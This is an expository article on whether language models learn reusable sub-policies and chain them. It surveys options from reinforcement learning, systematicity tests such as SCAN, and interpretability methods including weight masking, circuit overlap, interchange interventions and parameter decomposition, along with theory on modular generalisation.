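# Compositional internal control in language models: whether one network learns reusable sub-policies and chains them

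## What a reusable sub-policy would be, and three claims to keep apart

A language model is a neural network that produces answers, programs and plans by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Training adjusts all of the network's weights (the numbers that determine its computation) together. Engineers don't set aside one region for grammar and another for arithmetic, but a division of labour may still arise. Researchers who study compositional internal control ask whether a trained network has reusable procedures, called sub-policies, and can run them in new orders. Each sub-policy does one job, producing a stretch of purposeful behaviour or computation, and the network can use it in more than one task.

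A model might be asked for the antonym of "fast" with a capital first letter, so that the right answer is "Slow". The network may find "slow" and then capitalise it, or it may have memorised "fast" and "Slow" as a pair and never compute "slow" at all. The answer is the same either way. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks of this form to look for the intermediate step inside the network.

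The two-step account makes three claims. *Reuse* means one module serves several tasks. A module is a part of the network that does one identifiable job and that researchers can study or alter separately. For example, the module that capitalises "slow" would also capitalise "paris". *Chaining* means one module's result becomes the next module's input, as when the antonym step passes "slow" to the capitalising step, and that this still works for pairings that were absent from training. *Selection* means something inside the network determines which modules run, in what order and for how long.

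Each claim can hold without the next. A network could use one general capitaliser in dozens of tasks and still answer "Slow" from a memorised pair, which would be reuse without chaining. It could pass "slow" to the capitaliser only because the antonym module sits in an earlier layer, with no mechanism for picking another route, which would be chaining without selection. A person may also do the selecting, as when Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, first switched their internal controllers on by hand in the right order. The later claims can also hold without the earlier ones. A network might select among its modules but run only one per task, or it might contain a two-step pathway that serves only one task.

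### Options, and the word "sub-policy"

The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$ and takes an action $a$ according to its policy, a function $\pi(s,a)$ that gives the probability of each action in each state. Such a policy decides one step at a time, whereas people planning a trip make larger choices first. They choose between flying and driving long before they dial the first digit of a taxi firm's number.

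Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced the option in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* to capture these longer units. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The initiation set $I$ contains the states in which the option may start, the policy $\pi$ picks the actions while it runs, and the termination condition $\beta$ gives the probability that the option stops in each state the agent reaches. For example, an option for opening a door may start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. They use the word "subpolicy" for a routine with the same structure that moves a robot arm into position.

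The framework can express all three claims. An option is available in every state of $I$, whatever the larger task. Two options $a$ and $b$ compose into a new option $ab$, which runs $a$ until it stops and then runs $b$; if $a$ stops in a state outside $b$'s initiation set, $b$ does not run. Chaining therefore depends on the first option ending in a state where the second can start. The antonym case has the same requirement, since the antonym module must leave "slow" in a form that the capitaliser can take as input. A policy over options handles selection, choosing a new option each time one ends.

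Every policy over options also determines what Sutton and colleagues call a flat policy, a rule for choosing single actions given what has happened so far. An agent's actions reveal only its flat policy, and a system without options could act identically. Engineers who build hierarchical agents know the hierarchy exists because they put it there. For instance, *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta-controller that learns to choose options and a lower-level controller that learns to carry them out. An ordinary language model has no separate component for choosing options, so if it does select them, it does so in the same layers that do everything else.

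### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual design, the transformer, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. A layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP, or multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. In the notation of Yang and colleagues,

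$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + A^{l} + F^{l},$$

where $h^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $A^{l}$ the contribution of attention and $F^{l}$ that of the MLP. An early layer can thus deposit a result in the residual stream for any later layer to pick up, with no dedicated wire between the two. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. One run from input to prediction is a forward pass. A circuit is the subset of heads, MLPs and connections that researchers have found to account for the network's behaviour on one task.

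Chaining can take place within a single forward pass or across many. Within one pass, "slow" would appear in the residual stream at a middle layer, a later layer would capitalise it, and the model would output only "Slow". The number of layers limits the number of steps. Across passes, the model writes "the antonym is slow", and later passes use that text as input. Such a chain can run to thousands of steps. A reader can follow at least part of it, but the attention heads also use internal vectors from earlier positions that never appear in the text. Options, which run for many time steps and then stop, correspond most naturally to stretches of many tokens. A result about one setting does not automatically apply to the other, because a model that solves a problem by writing out the steps may fail when it has to answer at once.

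Work on these questions often uses two tools, linear probes and activation edits. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as the agent's current goal, from a network's internal vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the network may not use it. An activation edit changes those vectors while the network runs, for example by swapping in a vector from another prompt. Researchers then observe the output to test what the network's computation depends on.

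Training also has stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate the outputs in a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs, and training makes the ones that receive high reward more probable. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the model explores by varying individual tokens in this last stage, so it may hardly ever receive a reward that comes only after a long correct sequence. Trying out whole sub-policies instead of tokens would make the search much smaller, which gives engineers a practical reason to care whether sub-policies exist.

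### New combinations of known parts

Compositional generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts that appeared in training only in other combinations. Suppose a model learns to apply two operations to the word "fast", first one from the left and then one from the top.

| | capitalise it | give its first letter | write it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **antonym** | Slow (training) | s (training) | slow slow (test) |
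| **synonym** | Quick (training) | q (test) | quick quick (training) |
| **French word** | Rapide (test) | r (training) | rapide rapide (training) |

The model is trained on six of the nine cells, in which every operation occurs twice, and tested on the other three. A model that learned the operations separately should do well on those three, but one that learned only the six pairings as wholes would have no basis for solving them.

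Some tests of this kind are harder than others. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, revive a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994 for sentences. A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations of familiar words if each word stays in a grammatical position it occupied in training. A strongly systematic learner can also handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. By that standard the table is an easy test, because each operation keeps its place as the first or the second step. A harder test would start with an operation that appeared only as a second step in training. Outsiders usually don't know what text a large pretrained model was trained on, so they can't tell which cells are new to it. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models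 that researchers train themselves.

### From Fodor and Pylyshyn to SCAN

The dispute over such tests goes back to 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, used a fact about human speakers to criticize the neural networks of the day. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book, where a student could master any page without the others. They explained it by saying that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. A theory on which the mind manipulates structured symbols predicts this. A neural network, they argued, can represent one thought without being able to represent the other, so the theory of networks doesn't explain why people who can think one can always think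 the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could behave systematically, perhaps by implementing a symbolic system. In that case, they thought, the symbolic description would explain its behaviour. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) summarises two common replies from critics, that suitably specialised networks are more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed and that people are less systematic than the two claimed.

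Thirty years later, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the question experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They built SCAN, a set of 20,910 navigation commands made from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turn left, then jump, and "jump thrice" means jump three times. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one word at a time and were then the standard tool for translation, and varied which commands they held back for testing. When they held back a random fifth of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of those right. When the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

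In the most telling version, the network saw one command only on its own and every other command in full variety. For example, it was trained on "jump" alone, along with "run", "run twice", "walk left" and the rest, then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The best score was 1.2%. When "turn left" was the isolated command, the score was 90.3%, because turning left is also part of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had already seen the action in context. When training included 32 different composed "jump" commands, accuracy on new ones rose to 88.4%. These networks could generalise, but they needed many examples where a person would need one.

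Later work qualified this result but did not settle the argument. In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings and colleagues, including Baroni, showed that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reports large gains from an architecture that processes the two separately. Large pretrained models such as T5, when fine-tuned on similar tests, also did substantially better than standard architectures, though according to *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) they still fell short of the maximum score. The 1.2% therefore reflected how particular networks were built and trained rather than a general limit on neural networks.

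In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a transformer had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They had trained it on many tiny artificial languages in which made-up words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them, such as "repeat three times". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, retested the version that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They kept the grammar and example sentences of the original test and drew 100 new queries at random. The model answered 51 of them correctly under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 incorrectly under every assignment. It could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one or nine times. The retest badly damages the claim of perfect systematicity. It is weaker evidence about people, since nobody has given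 human subjects the new queries, and weaker still about large language models, which have a far broader training. *Whither symbols* is more favourable to this line of work, arguing that such training yields more human-like composition and that humans are also imperfect at following rules.

### Why answers do not settle what is inside

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even a score of 100% would not show that the model works by combining parts. A language with two names, *a* and *b*, and one relation, *R*, has only four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A model could behave perfectly by storing a list of the four. A test on unseen combinations rules out a bare list, which would have no entry for them, but a model could still pass in many other ways. Comparative psychologists found that some animals solved tasks meant to reveal a grasp of "same" and "different" by responding to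 how varied the set of items was. The SCAN network that did so well on "turn left" correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", which makes it unlikely that it had a clean module for "and".

The inference also fails in the other direction. A grammar with perfectly good symbols can include a rule that *a* may only come first, which allows *aRb* and forbids *bRa*. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's general conclusion that compositional representations do not entail systematic behaviour. Vegner and colleagues recount a real case, a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and others on a transformer whose task required it to recombine hidden variables. A probe could read those variables off the network's activations, but the rest of the computation did not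 use them when the combinations were new, and the network failed on those. It succeeded only after the experimenters added a second network that took the decoded variables as explicit input.

That leaves three serious views of what a trained network contains. The first is that it has recombinable parts, so the antonym module and the capitaliser are real components that work together in many tasks. Vegner and colleagues support this view by citing work that extracted components from trained language models and got predictable results from them in other contexts. The second is that the network is a large collection of narrow heuristics, each of which works for a group of similar, familiar cases. The best illustration is a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but the street map implied by its routes contained impossible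 roads, and the share of valid routes fell dramatically when the experimenters forced detours. The third is that the network has a single entangled solution, perhaps accurate even on new combinations, in which no part has a single function. Aljaafari and colleagues found something close to this in how models represent words and phrases, which was spread over many heads and layers.

More than one of these pictures could be true of the same network, since a large network could have separate parts for one task and an entangled solution for the next. Vegner and colleagues judge the evidence mixed and suggest it might stay so, because fully separate parts take up space and training also favours compact encoding. A network that relies on heuristics should at least score badly on some cases far enough from its training data. But recombinable parts and an entangled solution can give the same right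 answers everywhere. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to disable the part thought to capitalise words and check whether "Paris" loses its capital while the network still gives "slow" as the antonym of "fast".

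## How reuse, chaining and selection can be measured

An experimenter has to find the part of the network that capitalises words before disabling it. They can choose an operation and look for the weights that perform it, look for clusters in the network's connections, or compare the circuits the network uses for two tasks. Each method gives candidate modules, and further tests then show whether another module uses a candidate's output and what activates the candidate.

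### Switching off weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, find a module by identifying which weights a trained network needs for a given job. They freeze every weight $w_i$ and multiply it by a switch $b_i$, which is either 0 or 1. A learned number $l_i$ sets the probability that the switch is on, which starts at 0.9. They then train only these numbers, on examples of one job such as addition. The network must still give correct answers, while a penalty on the sum of the $l_i$ turns off the switches that the job doesn't need. The final switch settings form a mask, and the weights it keeps are the module. The switches are binary because a mask that could rescale weights might create a new function instead of revealing an existing one.

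In one experiment, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to output the last two digits of $a+b$ and of $c+d$. Each pair had its own input and output neurons. An efficient network would learn addition once and use the same weights for both pairs.

| Weights left in the network | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 100% |
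| only the mask for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
| everything except the mask for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |

The 1% in the second row proves little, since a mask for $a+b$ need not keep the weights that bring in $c$ and $d$. The last row shows that the network had learned addition twice, because it could still do one addition perfectly after losing every weight it needed for the other. A feedforward network, which has no loops, showed the same pattern less clearly, with 20% and 94% in the last row.

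When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. Sharing thus depended more on where numbers entered and left the network than on how similar the operations were. Even a network that learned a series of closely related image tasks shared few weights between them until it ran out of spare ones. These networks were small and each was trained on a narrow problem, so the results do not show what a large language model would do.

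Masks can also test whether a network that answers correctly uses the same weights across different combinations. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all SCAN commands, so that both could handle commands such as "jump twice". They then trained a mask on the smaller set from Lake and Baroni's test, in which "jump" appears only on its own. A general procedure for "twice" should remain after masking, because "run twice" requires it too. Yet accuracy on the composed "jump" commands fell sharply, and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action. The networks had been using some weights only for particular combinations. They may also have had a general procedure that the mask partly removed, since the penalty removes anything the smaller set doesn't require.

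### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for parts without choosing a job first. They treated neurons as points in a graph and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection, and used a standard algorithm to divide the neurons into groups $X_1, \ldots, X_k$. They scored the division with

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

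where $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the connections between a group and the rest of the network, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the connections of every neuron in the group. Each term is the fraction of a group's connection strength that leads out of it. They normally used 12 groups, so the score runs from 0, for groups with no links between them, to 12. One kind of untrained network scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

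A few very large weights can produce clusters by accident, so Filan and colleagues also scored versions of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer. Large image classifiers were reliably more clustered than 99 of 100 shuffled versions. Results for smaller networks depended on how they were trained.

Clusters of this kind need not have a specific function. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) treats structural separation and functional specialisation as two components of modularity, and tests for specialisation directly. Removing a cluster from an image network harmed accuracy more than removing a random group of neurons, but the clusters did not seem to specialise in particular classes of image. Csordás and colleagues add that a neuron can simply pass a signal along. Two tasks may use the same neurons but different weights, which a grouping of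 neurons cannot detect. Clusterability can therefore help find candidate modules, but it is only weak evidence that several tasks reuse them.

### Overlap between circuits

In language models, researchers more often find a circuit for each task and count the components that two circuits share. To find a circuit, they estimate how much the output would change if one component's activation came from a slightly different prompt, and keep the components with the highest scores. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either:

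$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 components and each of two circuits contains 100. Two random circuits would share about 10 components and cover 190 between them, for an index of 10/190, or about 0.05. They would almost never share even 20. If the two circuits actually share 60, they cover 140, and the index is 60/140, or about 0.43. The random baseline rises with circuit size, so two random circuits of 300 components would share about 90 and score about 0.18. The index also understates overlap when sizes differ. A circuit of 50 components wholly inside one of 200 scores only 0.25, so Csordás and colleagues also divide the shared weights by the size of the smaller set, which here gives 1.

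Even a baseline of the right size can mislead if circuits contain a disproportionate share of one type of component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that MLP blocks made up about 4% of the components of Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. In the example above, suppose both circuits contain the same 40 MLP blocks, plus 60 attention heads chosen at random from 960. They would share about 44 components and score 0.28, over five times the simple baseline, though they share only MLP blocks that might turn up for any task and about four heads by chance. Li and Subramani therefore match their random controls to the circuit in the type of component as well as the number.

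Overlap also leaves open whether the shared components do the same work in both tasks. Cross-task faithfulness tests this by running task B with only task A's circuit switched on. The result needs comparing with B's own circuit and with a random circuit of the same size. A high score would show that A's circuit is sufficient for B. The opposite test removes the circuit to see whether the task needs it. Li and Subramani measure this as

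$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a random control set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

Suppose the intact model scores 90%, removing a random set lowers the score to 80%, and removing the circuit lowers it to 20%. Necessity is the difference between the 80% and 20% scores divided by the intact score, which is 60/90, or 0.67. The random set serves as a baseline because removing almost anything from a network does some harm.

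Some components are necessary for every task, so finding them in two circuits isn't evidence of a common procedure. To check for this, Li and Subramani measure how much accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, then subtract the average loss when they remove other tasks' circuits instead. A difference near zero means that the task's own circuit is no more important to it than the other tasks' circuits are. Removing a reusable capitaliser would ideally cause a large drop in accuracy on every task that needs a capital letter and almost none on the rest.

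### How the choice of unit changes the answer

In such tests, a researcher using the same model and prompts could report that tasks share nearly all their components or almost none, depending on what counts as a component. When Li and Subramani used whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. When they applied the same method to individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But the neuron circuits varied more between examples of the same task. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% for the larger components.

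Measured overlap also depends on the method used to score components. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, whereas circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks averaged 0.56. An overlap figure is hard to trust unless it stays similar when the method, unit and threshold change.

One reason for the gap between units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and each neuron takes part in several. Two tasks can then use the same neuron or attention head for different features, which looks like reuse. Removing the neuron may also damage an unrelated task. Some researchers try to avoid this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani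 found that circuits made of such features behaved much like circuits of neurons. They were specific to a task but inconsistent from one example to the next.

### Swapping an intermediate result

If a model turns "fast" into "Slow" by chaining an antonym step and a capitalisation step, it should represent "slow" internally before it outputs "Slow". A linear probe can test for this representation, but the network may not use what the probe finds. For a more direct test, an experimenter can run the model on "hot", copy the internal vector that represents its antonym, "cold", and substitute it for the "slow" vector while the model processes "fast". If a later module capitalises whatever it receives, the model should then answer "Cold".

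Getting "Cold" is stronger evidence than showing that the edit makes the model fail, since many kinds of damage could prevent "Slow" but very few would produce "Cold". The copied vector might already contain the finished answer, but the experimenter can rule that out by taking the vector from a prompt that asks for the antonym written twice. "Cold" would then have to come from a capitaliser in the second run. If training also never paired antonyms with capitals, the same swap tests chaining in a new combination.

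Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. The theory behind it, causal abstraction, says that a network implements an algorithm if changes to the network's activations have the same effects as matching changes to the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, illustrate it with a task that has two steps:

$$y = \big((x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big).$$

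Given two pairs, the network should answer true if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm compares the left pair, compares the right pair, and then compares the two results. If the left pair matches and the right pair does not, the answer is false. Replacing the left-hand result with one from an input whose left pair does not match would make the algorithm compare false with false and return true. If the network works the same way, making this swap inside it should also change its answer to true. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With two possible answers, a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

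The experimenter also has to know which part of the activation vector $h$ holds the left-hand result. An alignment map $\varphi$ re-expresses $h$ in new coordinates, some of which represent that result. The experimenter swaps those coordinates and converts the vector back with $\varphi^{-1}$. The simplest map uses the neurons themselves as coordinates. A linear map rotates the space, so a variable can lie along directions that combine many neurons. A non-linear map can itself be a neural network. For linear and non-linear maps, researchers usually train $\varphi$ to make the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible.

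### Changing which module runs

Suppose a network passes "slow" either to a capitaliser or to a module that returns the first letter. To test selection, an experimenter would record which module runs on each prompt and train a probe to predict this from earlier activations. On a prompt where the capitaliser runs, the experimenter would then replace the signal the probe relies on with its value from a prompt where the first-letter module runs. If this signal selects the module, the model should answer "s" instead of "Slow", and "slow" should still be present in the middle layers. A random edit of the same size should not have this effect.

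The edit might also have put "s" directly into the residual stream. Disabling the first-letter module would settle this, because the "s" should disappear if the module produced it. For sub-policies that last many tokens, the experimenter can trigger the signal early and check that the current sub-policy stops and the next one starts.

Prompts that name the operations are a weak test of selection because the user has already chosen which operations to use. A prompt that states a goal without specifying the steps would show more about how the network selects operations.

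Csordás and colleagues came close to testing selection in an experiment on addition and multiplication, in which one input specified the operation. When they kept only the weights for multiplication, the feedforward network tended to multiply even if that input called for addition, so it could multiply without the part that chooses the operation. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled. The experiment did not test selection itself, because they did not change an internal signal to see whether one operation would replace the other. They suggest that selection may be hard to learn because an ordinary network has to use weights to send numbers from several places to one adder, and those weights also transform the numbers. The numbers then tend to arrive in different forms, which a single adder cannot process.

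### Explanations that fit too easily

Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on the alignment map, any network can match any algorithm for its task perfectly. The proof assumes that the network solves the task and that the set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is. It also assumes that the activations at each layer identify the input, that for every possible answer each layer has an activation that produces it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, work out the algorithm's answer and pick an activation that produces it. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter hopes to find in the network.

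They also showed that this can happen in practice. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, for whether the giver was named first or second. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained language models with random weights 100% of the time. They measured this on examples held out from the map's training, so testing on new examples of the same kind does not remove the problem. A linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

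An untrained network is an essential baseline, and a high score with a linear map is much better evidence of chaining than the same score with a flexible one. However, there is evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. A linear map could miss an intermediate result encoded this way, so a low score does not rule out chaining.

Several explanations can pass even a strict test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this through different intermediate results. It could combine "at least one input is true" with "not both are true", or "only the first is true" with "only the second is true".

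Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit in a small network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions. Both achieved perfect scores, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

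When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so it is unclear whether they would have more or fewer interpretations. The researchers acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at scale should explain why. They still counted 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

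Two tasks may seem to share no circuitry only because the search returned one of many possible circuits for each. A claim of chaining is hardly weakened if the same two steps fit in several places, but it is seriously weakened if a rival explanation has no such intermediate result. Méloux and colleagues discuss settling for explanations that predict and control behaviour, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test. The second option is better here because testing a prediction about a new combination can distinguish explanations that agree on all the old ones.

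Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, propose a test that does not need new combinations, which are hard to guarantee in models that others have trained. They show the model every example and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. Their task has 16 examples, in which each letter of a four-letter string determines four cells of a grid. A program that treats the letters separately needs a table of size 40, while one that lists the examples needs 320. They convert the program's size and errors into a score from 0 to 100. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row and 0.7 when each controlled four random cells. However, the program a model writes may differ from the procedure it uses internally, so invented operations, or a model that the researchers train themselves,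 are safer for internal tests.

### Taking the weights apart

The methods described so far rely on a chosen task or on units that the architecture provides. Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts in the weights. Goodfire, an interpretability company that develops the approach, argues that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computation that produced them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions for the parts. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A part that a model needed whenever it capitalised a word, and at no other time, would be a very good candidate for a module.

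Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, apply a newer version to a small language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece of the matrix responds to one input direction, $v_c$, and produces output along one direction, $u_c$. The method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that share neurons. Pieces from different matrices can combine into a larger component.

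Braun and colleagues also decomposed the attention layers, which earlier methods had struggled to do. For some prompts, they traced how the pieces influence one another and interpreted parts of the resulting graphs. In a post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, recorded by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they report that adversarial ablation, which looks for removals that would expose a mistake, seemed important for identifying the right pieces. They think this casts some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods have found. They also call the approach more or less ready for the large models people care about, but this is a forecast, since the published decomposition is of a small model.

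Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to interpret. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied a transformer in which most weights are zero. Even there, they found a single short description of what a weight does in only 12 to 31% of cases.

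## Theory: when training should produce parts that recombine

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in a trained network, while theorists ask whether training should produce reusable parts at all. This requires that a network of realistic size be able to represent a modular solution, that the training data rule out competing solutions, and that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, find the modular one. Most theorems address only one of these requirements, in networks much simpler than a language model.

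### Which training tasks reveal the modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, asked when the data rule out the rivals. Their teacher network contains $M$ modules, each a matrix of weights $\Theta^{(m)}$, and builds the weights for each task by adding a few of them together:

$$W(z) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} z^{(m)}\,\Theta^{(m)}, \qquad f(x) = a^{\top}\psi\big(W(z)\,x\big).$$

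The task code $z$ gives the amount of each module in the mixture, $\psi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $a$ turns the result into an output. This design is a hypernetwork, meaning that one part of it generates the weights of another. A student network of the same design learns from the teacher's inputs and outputs without access to $z$.

Schug and colleagues proved that a perfect student recovers the teacher's modules under three conditions. Every module needed later must appear in at least one training task. The modules must also be connected, meaning that no group of them appears only in tasks that exclude the others. The student must have too few modules to give each training task its own.

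The second condition is easy to miss. They illustrate compositional generalisation with an agent that has learned to push green boxes and to jump over red ones, and should then be able to jump over green ones. Taken literally, those two tasks are not connected. Suppose the weights for each task are simply the sum of an action module and a colour module. Adding some amount to "push" and subtracting it from "green" leaves both training tasks unchanged, but it changes the weights for jumping over green boxes, so the training data cannot determine them. One more training task, pushing red boxes, settles the matter:

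$$W_{\text{jump, green}} = W_{\text{push, green}} + W_{\text{jump, red}} - W_{\text{push, red}}.$$

The benefit grows with the number of modules. A hundred modules form 4,950 pairs, but as few as 99 pairs can connect them all. In the theorem, the number of training combinations a student needs grows only linearly with the number of modules.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a student with no training error. Even then, the student recovers the modules only up to a linear transformation. This matters for claims about reuse because a student could produce every combination with one module equal to "push plus jump" and another equal to "push minus jump", but disabling either module would damage both actions. The theorem also does not cover chaining, because the teacher adds its modules together instead of passing one module's result to the next. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*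 (2026) addresses part of this gap with a theorem that covers routing, the choice of which intermediate result a step uses.

### Attention as a network that configures another

A language model is not built as a hypernetwork, but its attention layers have the same algebraic form. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (2025), by five of the same researchers, makes this explicit. When a layer updates position $i$, head $h$ gives earlier position $j$ a weight $a_{hij}$, transforms the vector $x_j$ with a matrix $V_h$, and sends the result through an output matrix $O_h$. Adding up the heads and regrouping gives

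$$\sum_h O_h \sum_j a_{hij} V_h x_j \;=\; \sum_j \Big(\sum_h a_{hij}\, O_h V_h\Big) x_j.$$

The expression in brackets is a weight matrix that the layer builds for each pair of positions. The products $O_hV_h$ serve as the modules, and the attention weights as the task code $z$. For example, if one head's matrix carried a word's meaning and another's carried its spelling, the layer could transfer either or both by changing the attention weights.

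These attention weights come from the network's own earlier computation rather than from a code supplied by an experimenter, so they are a plausible mechanism for selection. But the algebra holds for every transformer, including one with random parameters, so it cannot show that training produces useful modules. The experiments in the same paper are better evidence. In transformers trained on abstract reasoning puzzles, the attention weights across heads predicted which operations the network was performing, even when the operations were combined in new ways. A modified layer that put a nonlinear step inside the assembled network generalised better. However, the puzzles had a known set of rules, which a language model's training text lacks.

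### When size and data are enough

In the finite-data experiments by Schug and colleagues, modular students generalised to new combinations, while monolithic ones, which use the whole network for every task, did not. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, show that monolithic networks can generalise this way too. They trained ordinary multilayer perceptrons on tasks from a teacher of the kind described above. They gave each network an input and a description of the task, then tested it on held-out tasks.

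More training tasks and larger networks both improved the results. The number of training tasks needed for good generalisation also grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues explain this with a theorem about size. A multilayer perceptron can approximate any such teacher to within an error $\varepsilon$ using a number of neurons of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} + M,$$

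with the size of each module held fixed. Suppose every task uses three modules. Going from 100 modules to 200 raises the number of possible triples from 161,700 to 1,313,400, about eight times as many. A network that memorised each triple would have to grow at the same rate, whereas the second term in the formula only doubles. A larger network has more room to memorise, but the modular solution is also increasingly economical by comparison.

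The theorem shows that the economical solution exists. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge that whether gradient descent must find it is an open question. Their argument that it does rests on experiments and on the observation that trained networks tend toward simple solutions. They also assume that the rule for combining modules in the task family has a compact description. If every combination had an arbitrary meaning, as idioms do, knowing the parts would not help.

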